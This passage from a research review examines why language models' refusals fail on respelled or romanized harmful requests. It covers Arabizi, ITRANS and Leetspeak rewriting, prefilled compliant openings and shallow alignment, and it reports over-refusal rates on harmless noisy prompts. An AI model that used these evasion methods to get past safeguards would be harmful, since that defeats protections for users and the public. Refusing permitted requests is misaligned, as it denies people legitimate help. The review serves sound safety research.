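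Even the on-topic answers were mostly harmless. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 548 on-topic answers, or 1.0% of all 12,000 replies. Of these, 50 answered rewritten requests and 66 answered the same requests in normal script. Rewriting therefore removed most of the refusals in these models without making harmful answers more common.

We can separate the loss of engagement from the loss of refusal. Since engagement means either answering or refusing the actual request, the refusal rate is

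$$P(\text{refusal}) = P(\text{engagement}) \times P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{engagement})$$

The refusal rate is the share of requests the models engaged with multiplied by the share of those they refused. That is 98.8% × 94% for Arabic and 30.4% × 84% for Arabizi. If the models had refused 94% of the Arabizi requests they engaged with, as they did in Arabic, their refusal rate would still have fallen to 29%, not far above the actual 25%. The same calculation for ITRANS gives 38%, compared with an actual 32%. In Leetspeak, the models refused 99% of the requests they engaged with, so the drop in engagement accounts for the whole fall in refusals.

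This calculation assumes that the model understood every request it refused, which may be wrong. Gemma 3 1B refused 59% of the ITRANS requests and gave no on-topic answers to the rest. But when Bin Safi asked it to convert ITRANS requests into Devanagari, its output was at least 50% similar to the correct text for only 22.5% of them. It may have been refusing strange text without understanding it.

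Bin Safi also found that models that engaged with more harmless Arabizi requests refused more harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models. Models that understand Arabizi better may refuse more harmful requests, but the correlation could also arise because refusing a harmless request counted as engaging with it. A model that refused anything strange would therefore score high on both measures.

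### Testing comprehension without a reply

To test comprehension directly, Bin Safi showed six of the models a rewritten request with four possible meanings, labelled A to D, and asked which one matched. For the Leetspeak potato question, the options might be boiling potatoes for salad, boiling potatoes for soup, boiling eggs for salad and baking potatoes for salad. Whichever of the four letters has the highest probability at the first position of the reply counts as the model's choice. The model never writes anything, so it can't refuse or comply.

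The wrong options were the three other requests that shared the most words with the right one, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a single word. Small models also tend to favour particular letters, so each question appeared four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. As a check, the models also had to pick out an exact copy of a text they were shown. If a model failed this more than 10% of the time, its result for that rewriting didn't count. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed the check, including all three for Gemma 2 9B.

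The next table gives the results for the other 12, based on 50 requests each. In each cell, the left number is the percentage of trials in which the model picked the right meaning, and the right number is the percentage of the same requests it engaged with in an ordinary reply.

| Model | Arabizi | ITRANS | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5 / 4 | 96.5 / 16 | 79.5 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5 / 10 | 95.0 / 22 | 82.0 / 22 |
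| Qwen3 8B | 85.5 / 16 | 97.5 / 28 | 82.5 / 16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Failed check | 80.5 / 44 | Failed check |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 / 20 | 55.5 / 32 | Failed check |

Recovery was higher than engagement in every case, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. However, a model that guessed would be right a quarter of the time. If it knows the meaning of a share $k$ of the requests and guesses on the rest, its score $r$ will be

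$$r = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{r - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This adjustment lowers Qwen3 4B's score on Arabizi only from 78.5% to 71%, but it lowers Llama 3.1 8B's from 42% to 23%, close to the 20% of requests Llama engaged with. Llama may have been unable to read most of the Arabizi. Nine of the 12 valid results come from Qwen models, so the evidence for a large gap comes mostly from one model family.

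A model might also match the sounds of Arabizi to Arabic letters without understanding either. To check this, Bin Safi repeated the test for Arabizi and ITRANS with the four options in English. Scores dropped to between 47.0% and 75.5%, still 15.0 to 53.5 points above engagement. The same models matched requests in normal Arabic or Hindi to English options 91% to 99% of the time, so translation was not the main difficulty, and matching letters probably raised some of the scores in the original test.

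After the correction for guessing, the three Qwen models could still identify the meaning of about 42% to 67% of the requests in this harder test, but engaged with only 4% to 28%. Llama's gap on ITRANS disappeared.

The other test asked models to restore the native script. The results are easy to score for ITRANS because its fixed rules give one correct answer, which a program can compare with the model's output. For at least 97.5% of requests, five of the six models produced text at least 50% similar to the original, and those five models' average similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. This is weaker evidence of understanding, since a model could convert the letters one by one without understanding the request. But most of the models could put the request back into roughly the form they usually refuse, and making them do so before answering often restored refusal.

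### Do models refuse the requests they can decode?

Being able to decode a request was not enough to make the models refuse it. Bin Safi counted a request as recovered if the model chose the right meaning in at least three of the four positions, which random guessing would achieve about 5% of the time. The models refused 18.0% of the 440 requests they recovered and 8.1% of the 160 they didn't. They were about twice as likely to refuse the requests they recovered, but still failed to refuse 82% of them. The exact ratio is uncertain because the group of unrecovered requests is small and contains no refusals in eight of the 12 combinations.

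A model might decode the request while replying and still fail to refuse it, or it might never decode the request unless something prompts it to. The off-topic replies support the second explanation, because a model that had decoded the request would presumably have answered it.

The multiple-choice test is also easier than an ordinary request, because the correct meaning is listed among four options and the question is directly about meaning. Recognising a meaning in a list is easier than producing it, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have found the meaning unaided. Bin Safi acknowledges that what the test measures may differ from what drives refusal in an ordinary reply. The study's title calls the meaning "recoverable but unused", which fits a model that can decode the text when asked. But "unused" could also suggest that the model had worked out the meaning when it replied,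 and the off-topic replies make that unlikely.

### The comprehension-failure account

Some researchers argue that models that seem safe in unfamiliar languages don't understand what they are reading. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They studied three models that take images as well as text. Two of them, PALO and Parrot, gave unsafe replies to 24% to 33% of harmful text requests in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in those languages. Instead, it described imaginary pictures, repeated filler or wrote about something irrelevant.

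The third model, Qwen3-VL, had much more multilingual training and showed the reverse pattern. It gave unsafe replies to 3% of requests in English and 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues conclude that better comprehension exposed gaps in safety training that poor comprehension had hidden in PALO. This is plausible, though the models also differ in many other ways.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar confusion in text models. They tested 27 models built for particular countries on local-language prompts designed to get past safeguards, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Models that gave fewer harmful replies tended to give more irrelevant ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of that correlation arises because a reply counted as harmful can't also be counted as irrelevant. But of seven models that gave harmful replies to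 fewer than 35% of the prompts, four produced more irrelevant replies than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French and English model, gave harmful replies to only 8% and scored near chance on a test of general knowledge.

Both studies infer comprehension from the replies, so they can't distinguish a model that couldn't read the request at all from one that could have identified it when asked but failed to do so while replying. Bin Safi's tests can distinguish the two, and they contradict the claim that the Qwen models were unable to understand the requests. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that the models failed to comprehend the requests while replying, which is probably what happened in most cases.

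The inputs also differ. Malik and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used whole languages, and a model that has barely learned Bengali cannot recover the meaning of a Bengali request. A model that handles Hindi well and can convert ITRANS into Devanagari may be able to do so for a Hindi request written in ITRANS. The stronger account could therefore be right about PALO in Bengali, and perhaps about Llama 3.1 8B in Arabizi, but wrong about Qwen3 8B in ITRANS.

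### When every missing refusal counts as a failure

Many studies of non-English or romanized requests don't distinguish off-topic replies from harmful answers. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, using both native-script and romanized text. Its free-text section counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, and by that rule safeguards failed close to 100% of the time in every model. But the prompts wrapped harmless tasks, based on Wikipedia text, in instructions that imitate an attack. A reply counted as a jailbreak could therefore have been off-topic or an appropriate answer.

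In another part of the test, the models had to state in a fixed format whether they were refusing or complying. The attack success rate was 75.5% for native-script prompts and 41.6% for romanized ones. The lower rate may partly reflect misreading rather than greater safety, because replies that broke the format counted as abstentions, and a model that struggled to read a romanized prompt might well break the format more often. The fixed format can therefore count a misreading as a safe response, while the free-text rule can count it as a safety failure.

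Sorting the replies by hand avoids both errors. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) did this for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 failed to refuse 83% of the requests in Arabizi. It misunderstood 61%, only translated or converted another 18%, and gave unsafe answers to 3.5%. Counting only refusals would have given a failure rate about 24 times the rate of unsafe answers.

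Correct translations are also evidence of understanding, because a model must decode a request to translate it correctly. GPT-4 refused 68% of the requests written in Leetspeak and misunderstood only 1%, but it converted or translated 27% without answering or refusing them. So a model that reads the text well can also fail to refuse a request without giving a harmful answer, by treating the request as text to convert.

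Counting only harmful replies creates the opposite problem, because confused replies then count as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary community project, tested the multilingual model Tiny Aya Global on harmful prompts that mixed English with another language. If replies had been sorted only into safe and unsafe, 96% would have counted as safe. The model refused 66% of the prompts, and around 30% of its replies were confused, for example because they were in the wrong language or treated the prompt as a translation exercise.

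### Reading the words and missing the harm

A model might decode noisy text and still miss that it describes something dangerous. Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested this in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* by asking seven commercial models to judge, yes or no, whether a message showed signs of risk. The 400 messages concerned suicidal thoughts, distress, threats or manipulation. Each came in English, in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) and in a mixture of the two.

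The results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 40% of the messages in English and 17% in Roman Urdu, while GPT-4o mini flagged 72% in English and 80% in Roman Urdu. Some of the largest drops were for indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 81% of these in English, 53% in Roman Urdu and 30% in the mixed version. The mixed messages contained more English words than the Roman Urdu ones, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't easily explain why the model did worst on them.

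Jamil and Rafi included no harmless messages, so a model that flagged every message would have scored 100%. Many of the messages were also mild, which may be why detection was low even in English. They compared Roman Urdu with English, so the language changed along with the script. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tentatively compares romanized Urdu with Urdu in its usual script, and the models' labels were more stable on the romanized text. That result comes from a single dataset of romanized Urdu, but it raises the possibility that some of the drop comes from Urdu itself.

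A yes-or-no question about harm also prompts the model to look for risk, so it measures whether the model can recognise harm when asked. A model that passes may still fail to represent the harm while replying to the request. Testing whether it does requires measuring the model's internal vectors.

### Would better readers answer more?

If confusion keeps small models from answering harmfully, models that read noisy text better might give more harmful answers, but they might also refuse more. Al Ghanim and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest both can happen. Across three ways of writing the same Arabic requests in Latin letters, misunderstandings fell from 61% to 46% to 29%. Refusals rose from 17% to 32% to 36%, and unsafe answers from 3.5% to 10.2% to 12.1%.

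Bin Safi points to a similar sign in Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the ten models. It engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests and answered 14%, more than any other model. That is about one answer for every six requests it engaged with, although it had refused 97% of the same requests in Arabic. Its rate of specific harmful content in Arabizi was also the highest, at 4.0%, but that is only eight replies. The model read ITRANS even better, engaging with 94% of the requests, yet its rate of specific harmful content there was just 2.0%.

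Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of a model that answers requests it would normally refuse. It refused 90% of the requests in Devanagari but only 9% in ITRANS, where it answered 25.5%. It therefore answered about three-quarters of the ITRANS requests that it either answered or refused. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern, though only 4.5% of the model's ITRANS replies contained specific harmful content. Llama was also one of the weaker models at reading the input in the recovery tests, so reading ability can't be the only thing that determines whether a model answers.

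Bin Safi stopped each reply after 96 tokens, less than a hundred English words, so some answers may have been cut off before they reached the dangerous details. In a check on five of the models with replies of up to 256 tokens, 11 of 750 replies to rewritten requests (1.5%) contained specific harmful content. The rate did not exceed 4.0% for any combination of model and rewriting. All the harmful requests came from one public collection, AdvBench, so other kinds of request might give different results.

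The bigger uncertainty is about frontier models, which Bin Safi didn't test. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that disguised and otherwise manipulated prompts reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. Confusion is therefore unlikely to protect the strongest models as much.

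Whether a model refuses or answers probably depends on how its developers trained it. Choi and colleagues also tested ten frontier models on their local-language prompts, and almost none of the replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 2.8% of the prompts and Mistral Large 3 with 98.8%.

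## Is safety training too narrow to cover noisy text?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that pretraining gives a model many abilities that safety training never covers, because the pretraining data is much larger and more varied. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. Noisy text seems to fit this explanation, since it is common on the web but probably rare in safety data.

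Wei and colleagues offered this as a likely or plausible hypothesis, without counts, because they had no access to the training data of the models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3). They also proposed a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

Noise alone had little effect in their tests. They sent the models 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests in clean text and 84% in Leetspeak, a difference of three requests. Claude v1.3 refused all of them in both forms. The most successful prompts combined several methods, some of which relied on competing objectives, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

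### What do safety datasets contain?

Developers of frontier models don't publish their safety data, so the best evidence about its contents comes from open projects. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents a family of open chat models built on Llama 3.1 and lists the collections of prompts used to train them. About 12% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning (110,983 of 939,344) concerned safety or other reasons not to comply, such as questions that lack necessary information. Fewer still teach refusal, because the safety collections also contain harmless requests that look harmful, paired with ordinary answers.

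The safety prompts came from three collections. The table compares them with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied part of the general training data.

| Collection | Prompts used | Purpose | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | Safety | Language models |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | Safety | Language models (87%), annotators (11%), real users (2%) |
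| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Safety and other non-compliance | Language models and the makers of earlier datasets |
| WildChat | 100,000 | General chat | Real users |

The percentages for WildGuardMix come from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) and describe the dataset's full training set of 86,759 items. If Tülu 3's developers sampled it evenly, they took only about 1,800 harmful prompts written by people, including about 540 typed by real users. The general data had 100,000 prompts from real users.

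*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, and language models then reworded them using methods that the researchers had found in real users' attempts to get past safeguards. The researchers first read about 200 of these attempts and identified 35 methods by hand, mostly forms of role play, fictional framing and extra instructions. None of the 35 was a misspelling or a change of script, and the closest was the use of code words. GPT-4 then found thousands more methods, which may include some kinds of noise.

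Language models rarely make typos unless asked, so safety prompts written mainly by models are probably much cleaner than the general chat data, which includes prompts typed by people. This is an inference from who wrote the prompts, because nobody seems to have published a count of misspelled or respelled prompts in these collections. The difference may have grown in later models, since Ettinger and colleagues added more WildChat prompts to the instruction data for Olmo 3.

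General chat data can contain refusals too, so the contrast isn't absolute. *WildTeaming* found refusals in the general training data for Tülu 2, the previous version. A model could therefore have been trained on a real user's garbled harmful request paired with a refusal.

### What happens when safety data covers only direct requests?

Noisy safety examples are rare, but showing that their absence weakens refusal requires training otherwise similar models on different safety data. *WildTeaming* did this with clean text. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples, after filtering out refusals, and added different parts of WildJailbreak. Each part contained both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes.

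| Safety data added | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% |

A model whose refusal training covered only direct requests almost never answered them harmfully, but it still answered more than half of the reworded ones. Training on reworded requests nearly eliminated those answers. It also transferred better to direct requests than the reverse, though incompletely, reducing harmful answers from 59.1% to 20.8%. Training on both kinds reduced them to 3.1%.

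This is good evidence that the range of safety examples affects what a model refuses. The reworded requests were in fluent English, so unreadable text and unfamiliar spelling can't explain the results. Their extra instructions and fictional settings probably made them harder to refuse by creating competing objectives, but the model still learned to refuse them once its training included examples.

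The broader training may work less well than the table suggests, because the same process produced the reworded requests for both training and testing. The improvement was smaller on an older set of jailbreak prompts from another source. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of those prompts when trained on no safety data, 43.7% when trained on direct requests only, and 14.0% when trained on both direct and reworded requests.

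Noise is therefore one case of a wider failure. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues describe this failure as safety not generalizing across inputs with the same meaning. They found it when they spread requests over several turns, divided them between images or translated them. To explain fully why refusal fails on noisy text, we should also explain these cases or show why noise is different. Broken words and odd characters alone can't explain why refusal fails on fluent rewordings.

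Safety training does transfer somewhat between kinds of input. Vega and colleagues found that adversarial training on requests ending in nonsense strings also made a model more resistant to random character noise, though less so when the noise was lighter.

### Why does answering carry over when refusal doesn't?

The pretraining explanation is incomplete. Pretraining teaches a model to read noisy text, but the model learns to follow instructions mainly in post-training, which is also where it learns to refuse. If post-training is too narrow for refusal to carry over to noisy text, we might expect instruction following to fail there too. Wei and colleagues argued that instruction-following training can generalize better than safety training, and that the difference may grow with model size, but they didn't explain why.

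One answer is that post-training makes answering the default and refusal an exception. Nearly nine in ten of Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts have nothing to do with safety or non-compliance, so a model can do well on most of its training by answering whatever it receives. To refuse, it also has to detect something specific about the request. Suppose it computes a harm score $s(x)$ for each request $x$ and refuses only when

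$$s(x) > b$$

where $b$ is a fixed threshold. Suppose also that noise weakens the score, multiplying it by some λ between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 1, a harmful request that scores 1.5 in clean text gets a refusal. If noise halves the score to 0.75, the model answers. A harmless request that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gets an answer both times. Noise that damaged every kind of processing equally would still remove only refusals, because answering doesn't depend on crossing a threshold.

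No study seems to have tested this argument directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments that removed refusal examples from training data. Tülu 2's original training data contained some refusals, and a model trained on it gave harmful answers to 20.8% of direct requests. After *WildTeaming* filtered out the refusals, the rate rose to 59.1%. In a similar experiment in *Tulu 3*, removing the safety data lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged. Refusal therefore depends partly on its own training examples, not only on general instruction training.

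But the same experiments suggest that answering isn't simply the default. The model trained without refusals still refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, another test of direct requests, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on the original data. It refused only 8.4% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately. The filter searched for stock phrases and may have left some refusals in the training data, or the base model may have learned to refuse from examples in its pretraining data.

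Noise can also increase refusal of harmless requests, which the threshold model rules out. Zhang and colleagues found that changing ordinary letters to Cyrillic look-alikes raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 33%, even though the prompts in both conditions included a notice that the text was encoded. Some of these refusals may only have been confused replies, because the judge counted irrelevant replies as refusals. But if some of the added refusals were real, the model must have treated the odd text itself as a reason to refuse.

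The default can also depend on the training data. When *WildTeaming* added only harmful examples from WildJailbreak to the training data, leaving out the harmless look-alikes, the model refused 54.4% of harmless reworded requests. With the look-alikes included, it refused 1.6%. Without the look-alikes, the model had apparently learned to treat the style of a request as a sign of harm. A model could learn the same about noisy text if nearly all the noisy requests in its post-training data were harmful, although ordinary users' typos make that unlikely for mild noise.

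The default-and-exception argument helps explain why Bin Safi found that small models mostly gave off-topic replies to rewritten requests. This would be strange if the models had understood the requests and only failed to refuse them. But a model that has learned to write a helpful-looking reply to any user message may do so even when it hasn't decoded the message. In these models, the habit of replying often carries over to heavily rewritten text, while the ability to follow instructions fails along with refusal. That removes much of the contrast between instruction following and refusal that the argument was meant to explain, at least for small models and heavy noise.

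### Does more post-training narrow the gap?

If safety training is confined to clean text, further post-training should improve a model's behaviour on clean requests more than on noisy ones. Tülu 3 is useful for testing this because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, all built on the same base weights. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had preference training, and the third had both, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

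They sent each version the same 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests, both in clean text and with look-alike letters. The noisy requests again came with a notice about encoding.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean, harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Clean harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
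| Noisy, harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Noisy, harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Noisy harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Difference between the two gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

From the first version to the last, the harm gap rose by 0.25 in clean text and by 0.26 in noisy text, so the difference between the two gaps hardly changed. The improvement in noisy text is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38).

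Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training affects how the model handles noisy text but doesn't fix the shortfall. This is correct for the absolute difference between the clean and noisy harm gaps. But the noisy gap grew from 36% of the clean gap to 58%, so the model kept more of its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. A clean harm gap of 0.80 also leaves less room to improve than a gap of 0.46. It would therefore go too far to call the shortfall permanent, although it was still large in the finished model.

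The gains came almost entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. Those refusals fell by 29 percentage points in clean text and 31 points in noisy text, while refusals of harmful requests fell slightly in both. The first version refused nearly all noisy requests, including 79% of harmless ones, which is further evidence against the idea that answering is always the default. Later training made the model less indiscriminate, and that improvement carried over to noisy text with about the same effect.

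These results count against a strong version of mismatched generalization, in which post-training on mostly clean prompts has no effect on noisy requests. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the effects carry over but noisy requests still lag behind clean ones. Another difficulty is that the noisy harm gap improved from 0.29 to 0.46 in the last stage, when training rewarded checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and gave no direct reward for refusing harmful requests. Better general instruction following may have helped the model interpret the noisy requests or the notice that came with them. However, the confidence interval covers only the change across the whole pipeline, so the size of the last-stage increase is uncertain.

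The experiment also can't isolate the effect of adding more noisy safety examples, because none of the training stages varied their number, and the stages changed the training method along with the mix of prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the effect of the notice about encoding from that of the letters in earlier versions of Tülu 3, although the notice caused most of the loss of the harm gap in the finished model.

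### Can missing practice with the script explain it?

A drop in refusal supports mismatched generalization only if the model can understand the text. A model that has seen too little Arabizi might fail to refuse requests written in it even if safety training covered every script, so Bin Safi's other two rewritings are better tests.

Because ITRANS follows fixed rules, a model can work it out without having seen much romanized Hindi. Refusal still fell by about 61 percentage points, averaged over the ten models, so a lack of romanized Hindi in the training data is not enough to explain the drop. The control isn't perfect, since a model must still learn the rules from somewhere. Most of the models Bin Safi tested could convert ITRANS back into Devanagari when told to, so they probably knew the rules, but they may not apply them automatically.

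A shortage of Arabic or Hindi safety examples can't explain the drop in refusal on Leetspeak. English is presumably the best-covered language in these models' safety training, yet respelling it in Leetspeak lowered refusal from 98.0% to 47.8%. Switching to Arabic or Hindi in normal script lowered refusal only to 93.2% for Arabic and 92.5% for Hindi.

This pattern is hard to explain with a simple version of the hypothesis. Normal Arabic differs from English in both words and script, yet it affected refusal much less than replacing some English letters with digits did. Developers may have included Arabic and Hindi safety examples, or the models may convert familiar languages into similar internal vectors before deciding whether to refuse. But mismatched generalization alone doesn't predict which inputs safety training will cover. Unless researchers measure coverage independently, they risk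 calling an input uncovered just because refusal failed on it.

### Where are the harmful answers?

Bin Safi raises a more direct objection. If safety training applied only to the original script, and the models still understood and followed the rewritten requests, they should have given harmful answers. They rarely did. Most of the missing refusals became off-topic replies, and training the models to refuse in more scripts would not directly address that problem.

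The objection is strong for the ten models Bin Safi tested, but it may not apply to models that read noisy text fluently. Bin Safi accepts this and suggests that safety training across scripts would help once a model reads the script well. The largest model tested, Gemma 3 27B, had the highest rates of both on-topic answers and specific harmful content in Arabizi, though its rate of harmful content was only 4%.

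Wei and colleagues found a clearer change between two OpenAI models in 2023. They sent requests in a standard computer encoding, with instructions to reply in the same encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them, giving unclear replies to 91% of the requests and on-topic answers to only 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered 34%, although it had answered only 3% of the same requests in clean text. GPT-4 could read the encoding better, and it gave a mixture of refusals and answers instead of confused replies, as mismatched generalization predicts.

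That comparison involves only 32 requests and two old models, and the instruction to reply in code may itself have weakened refusal. Better reading also didn't always lead to harmful answers. Claude v1.3 understood most of the encoded requests and answered 38%, but it refused every request in Leetspeak. A model's ability to read a kind of noise makes harmful answers possible, but how often they occur also depends on whether its refusals carry over to that kind of noise.

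## Is refusal decided only in the first few words of the reply?

Narrow safety data might explain why a reply to a noisy request doesn't begin with a refusal, but not why the model rarely refuses a few sentences later, when its own answer may have spelled out the harm in clean text. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow alignment. If they are right, a model that doesn't refuse at the start will seldom refuse later.

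If refusal is decided only in the first few words of the reply, that would explain why a model that fails to refuse at the start doesn't refuse later. Why noise causes the initial failure is a separate question, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

### Where safety training changes a reply

To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models behind them. At each position $k$ in a reply, both models receive the same request $x$ and the same reply so far, $y_{<k}$, and each gives every possible next token $v$ a probability. The per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

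$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Suppose that at the first position in the reply, the chat model gives "I" a probability of 90%, "Here" 5% and everything else 5%, while the base model gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The divergence is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. Suppose that at a later position, the chat model gives three options probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the base model gives them 45%, 33% and 22%. The divergence there is only 0.005.

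One study measured how much the predictions of safety-trained chat models diverged from those of models with no safety training. It measured this along harmful answers to 330 requests, because a thoroughly safe model should resist such an answer at every step. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat models predicted largely the same words as the models with no safety training.

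Another test shows why changing the opening might be enough. Base models were made to begin their replies with a refusal phrase, then continued freely. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

| Opening of the reply | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

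These models had no safety training, so their replies became safer because of the opening phrase alone. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it when to begin a reply with a few stock words.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) gives similar evidence from a method that mixes a safer model's predictions into the reply. With Llama 3.1 8B, mixing over the first three tokens raised refusal of harmful requests from 30.4% to 92.7%, and continuing past six tokens added only about 4 points. But refusal of harmless requests in XSTest also rose, from 5.6% to 40.0%. Controlling the opening makes a model refuse, but the model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

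### Why training stops at the opening

Ordinary safety data gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write examples that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide that practice either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalise.

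Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training updates a model. The usual penalty for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that token's score is $p-1$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the slope is −0.95, so training pushes that word's score up strongly. If it already gives a later word 0.9, the slope is only −0.1. Most of the learning then happens at the start of the refusal, because the base model already gives the later words high probability once the refusal has begun.

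Their proof assumes that the probability of later tokens approaches 1. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, that probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, where the slope is still −0.5. The argument therefore explains why training affects later tokens less, but not why it would have no effect on them.

The same tendency keeps harmful answers going. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed inside a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long safe beginning. So the opening alone doesn't decide the outcome. A model tends to continue whatever the most recent text has started, and the opening usually matters most because the rest of the reply builds on it.

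The pattern also depends on the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding. Its training changed the probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, rather than mainly in the first few tokens.

### How often does a model change course?

Refusals that begin as answers are rare in clean text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters and found 31 (0.36%) that began by complying and then declined. In those 31, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply, nearly always before the model had given any of the requested content.

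The 0.36% is the share of refusals that came late, not the share of harmful answers that models started and then stopped. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests at once, starts to answer the other 10, and then stops itself in 5 of them. Only 0.5% of its refusals come late, but it stops half of the harmful answers it starts. The replies also ended after 128 tokens, so the count leaves out any refusal that would have come later.

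Qi and colleagues tested more directly whether Llama 2 7B Chat corrects itself, by starting its replies with part of a harmful answer. It went on to give a harmful answer to 42.1% of requests after a five-token start and 57.0% after a 40-token start, so it often avoided continuing even after 40 tokens. But it would have refused nearly all these requests without the added text, so it had presumably recognised the harm. A model that starts answering because it missed the harm may be less likely to stop.

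Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used replies with fixed compliant openings to find out when refusal fails. The main tests covered four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, fixing the opening cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then strengthened the model's internal signal of harm at different points in the reply. Strengthening it over the fixed opening and roughly the next seven tokens brought refusal back to 42%, about as much as strengthening it over the fixed opening and all 18 generated tokens. Even a signal twice as strong restored only 6% over the second half of that stretch and 9% at a single position near the start.

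Refusal in that model therefore depends on an early stretch of the reply rather than on a single word. Part of the recovery may come from any disturbance to the model, since a random signal of the same size restored refusal in 14% of cases in a related test. When Kwon instead inserted the difference between the model's internal states when it refuses and when it complies, refusal returned in 74% of cases, while a random change of equal size had no effect.

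The model processes the request before it reaches the reply, so the fixed opening cannot have hidden the harm in the request. Input noise changes the request itself, so it can weaken the model's detection of harm before any reply begins. Kwon also distinguishes fixing a reply's opening from changing the prompt.

A model can also refuse without its usual opening. Howard and colleagues sampled replies from Qwen2.5 7B at increasing temperatures, using harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of refusals with a stock opening fell from 75.8% to 51.1%, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2% of all replies. The model mostly declined in other ways, such as warning about the request or steering the user elsewhere. If refusal were only a habit of producing certain first words, the model should have refused far less often as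 those words became less common.

### Training a model to refuse partway through

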